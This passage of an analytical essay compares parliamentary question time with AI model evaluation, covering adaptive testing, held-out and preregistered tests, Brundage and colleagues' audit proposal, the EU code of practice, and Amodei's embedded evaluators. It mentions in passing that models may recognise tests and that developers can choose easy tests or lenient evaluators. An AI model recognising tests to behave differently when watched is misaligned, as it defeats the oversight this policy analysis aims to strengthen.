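It may not produce an answer, though. Theresa May gave explicit replies to 27% of questions in broadcast interviews but only 11% of Corbyn's in parliament. Corbyn had six turns, so he could repeat a question just as an interviewer can. Something else about interviews probably helped, such as a more neutral questioner or the absence of a cheering crowd. The three parliaments in McGowan's study that routinely allowed supplementary questions also had higher answer rates than Australia's, but they differed from it in other ways.

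In adaptive testing, the tester chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers. Suppose a tester has 1,000 questions to spread over 20 subjects, and the model fails 5% of the time in one subject and never in the others. Asking 50 questions per subject gives a 92% chance of catching at least one failure, but would usually catch only two or three. If the tester starts with 25 per subject and spends the other 500 on any subject that produced a failure, the chance of finding the fault falls to 72%. But if the tester finds it, the extra questions should reveal about 25 more failures, which may be enough to work out what causes them.

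The tester pursued the fault on purpose, so the number of failures reflects the search more than ordinary use and can't be treated as a rate. About 27 failures in 1,000 questions is 2.7%, but the model's true average over the 20 subjects is 0.25%.

### Held-out questions and tests registered in advance

Held-out questions keep the developer from seeing a test in advance. An outside evaluator writes them and shows them to nobody at the company, so the developer can't train the model on them. The developer can still prepare for the subject, as a minister's staff do before question time.

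Questions are hard to keep secret after their first use, because the model normally runs on the developer's computers and the developer may record the prompts. The evaluator then has to write new questions, get the developer to promise not to store the old ones, or run the model somewhere the developer can't see the prompts. Readers can't inspect secret questions either. As a partial solution, the evaluator can publish a digital fingerprint of the question file before the test and release the file once the questions are no longer in use. Anyone can then check that the evaluator didn't change the questions after seeing the answers. These measures don't prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested.

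Registration deals with the choice of conditions and results. Before running a test, the developer files a plan with an outside body and commits to publishing the results, whatever they are. The plan specifies the model version, the elicitation setup, the number of attempts, the grading rule and the result that would change the developer's decision. Medical researchers register clinical trials in a similar way. If a developer ran five batches of questions, a reader could look up all five instead of seeing only the best. Reed and colleagues examined three system cards and found that none stated what result would have changed the company's conclusion. Registration would have put that information on record.

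A registered test can still be easy. A developer might also try several tests privately and register the one its model is sure to pass, which an outsider could discover only by checking the company's internal records. Testers also can't register questions that occur to them halfway through an investigation. Adaptive testers can fix their budget and stopping rule in advance, but should report the unplanned questions separately.

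### A package of reforms for question time

A parliament can combine several remedies. In May 2021, the House Standing Committee on Procedure (2021) recommended at least 21 questions a day in Australia's lower house:

- at least ten from the opposition, with one supplementary question a day;
- five ordinary questions from government members;
- five from government members about their constituencies;
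- one from a member outside both sides.

It also proposed limiting questions to 30 seconds and answers to two minutes, and restricting the practice of ending questions by asking about alternative approaches. Ross Vasta, the committee's chair, told the Parliament of Australia that a roster would set the order in which government members asked questions, and that the package would limit opportunities for Dixers (planted questions).

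The roster would have taken the choice of questioner away from the whips, but a minister's office could still have written the question. The time limit would probably have done more. If ministers had used the full two minutes on each of the ten government questions and kept to their old average of 1 minute 19 seconds on the other 11, government questions would have taken about 58% of the answering time. With an equal split of questions and the old averages, they would have taken 68%.

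Only the House could adopt the changes, and the mix of questions the committee wanted has not come about. The opposition averages 6.7 questions a sitting, well short of ten, according to a count its manager of business published in 2026. Members outside both sides have asked more than the committee proposed, with almost three a sitting in the parliament elected in 2022.

### Audits of AI developers

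In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues made a more ambitious proposal for AI. Private auditors would check developers' claims about safety and security, using secure access to non-public information. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and would set their own measures instead of checking those the company picked. They could also change an audit's scope when a problem emerged, which amounts to a right to follow up.

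The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires auditors to see more private information and examine more of the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all developers of the most capable models, and recommend that the leading few reach the second soon.

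They want to protect the auditors' independence through compulsory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and standard contracts that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Each finding would lapse when there was a change in the conditions it depended on, such as the software around a model. They acknowledge that auditing could become a formality if standards slipped.

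The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. The code's 2025 safety and security chapter commits signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as testing models themselves. They need not use outside evaluators if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early but found nobody qualified. The code mainly changes who asks the questions, since signatories still appoint the evaluators.

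Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a safety framework setting out how they will identify and limit the most serious risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Seven of the companies scored zero on internal audit, and most scored near zero on looking for risks not yet identified. The scores measure written commitments, not what the companies do, and a young industry was bound to compare poorly with aviation.

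Still, a law that relies on these frameworks leaves much of the choice of topic to developers. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, but a developer that promised little in its framework has few commitments to break.

### Amodei's proposals

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged the problem of developers choosing their own evidence. He noted that the company's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, welcomed the line as support for her argument that a long document isn't necessarily a complete one. As a remedy, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the access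 of an employee. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started work on these terms and would publish its results.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Stanton (2026) describes its requirements in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Developers would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. The other two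 principles would slow the pace of development.

Compulsory outside testing would take the choice of topic and question away from the developer, at least for the risks the law covered. The power to block a model's release matters too, because at present a company can publish a worrying result and release the model anyway.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic. One academic told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any such law, while another thought some Republicans might now cooperate with the Democrats, who take control of Congress in January. In October, David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump, had attacked Anthropic's earlier draft bill. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of its ideas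 could be reasonable for true frontier companies. But the bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and he said this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He objected to how many companies would face outside questions, which a higher threshold could address.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises Anthropic from the other side. He agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause. But he considers even Anthropic's practices, which Amodei hopes other developers will copy, "woefully inadequate".

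### Objections to outside questioners

Developers can fairly complain that outsiders are biased too. An evaluator that becomes known for alarming discoveries has a reason to look for them, and may end up asking hostile questions like Simon Crean's five-part questions about Iraq. Testers can reduce this problem by using hostile questions only to find the worst case, and randomly drawn questions to estimate how often a behavior occurs. Brundage and colleagues also propose giving companies a formal chance to correct factual errors, but no influence over the conclusions.

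Outsiders also know less about the system. A developer's staff know how they trained the model and where earlier versions went wrong, so they may well write more searching questions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes from the same fact that external evaluators need to be embedded in the company. Outsiders have often tested only the finished model shortly before release, which could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier. Some risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing does not depend on Apollo's view. Developers could also suggest topics, provided that outsiders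 could add others and wrote the questions.

A detailed account of how a model helped to design a pathogen would be dangerous to share widely, and training methods are valuable to competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors view such material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality, or having an AI model summarise it for them. But a summary brings back the selection effect unless the auditors can check it against the originals. METR attached a notice of redactions to its October assessment, but readers still could not see the redacted evidence. Brundage and colleagues would therefore send the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

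Dependence on the developer for money and access is harder to fix. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to spend at least $1 billion on embedded evaluation over five years. It acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it even though Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better.

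Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, even though METR refuses cash from developers. METR accepts free use of models, which would otherwise be expensive. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and METR itself says some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges also rejects the comparison with bank supervision, because Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

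METR's October review criticised Anthropic's risk report, and Anthropic let the criticism stand. This is evidence against the claim that such reviews are no check at all, but one case doesn't show what would happen if a finding threatened a product launch. Gyges is right that only a legal duty would settle this, and Amodei's November outline would create one by requiring every frontier company to give access.

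A legal duty to hire an evaluator would still let the developer pick a lenient one. If each of five evaluators had an independent 20% chance of passing an unsafe model, a developer that could consult all five and publish one verdict would have a 67% chance of getting at least one pass. If a regulator assigned the evaluator, the chance would stay at 20%. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic has proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators for this reason. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to make sure evaluators have funding. A levy on all frontier developers could provide that funding without tying any evaluator's income to the company it tests, although the evaluators would then depend on whoever controlled the fund.
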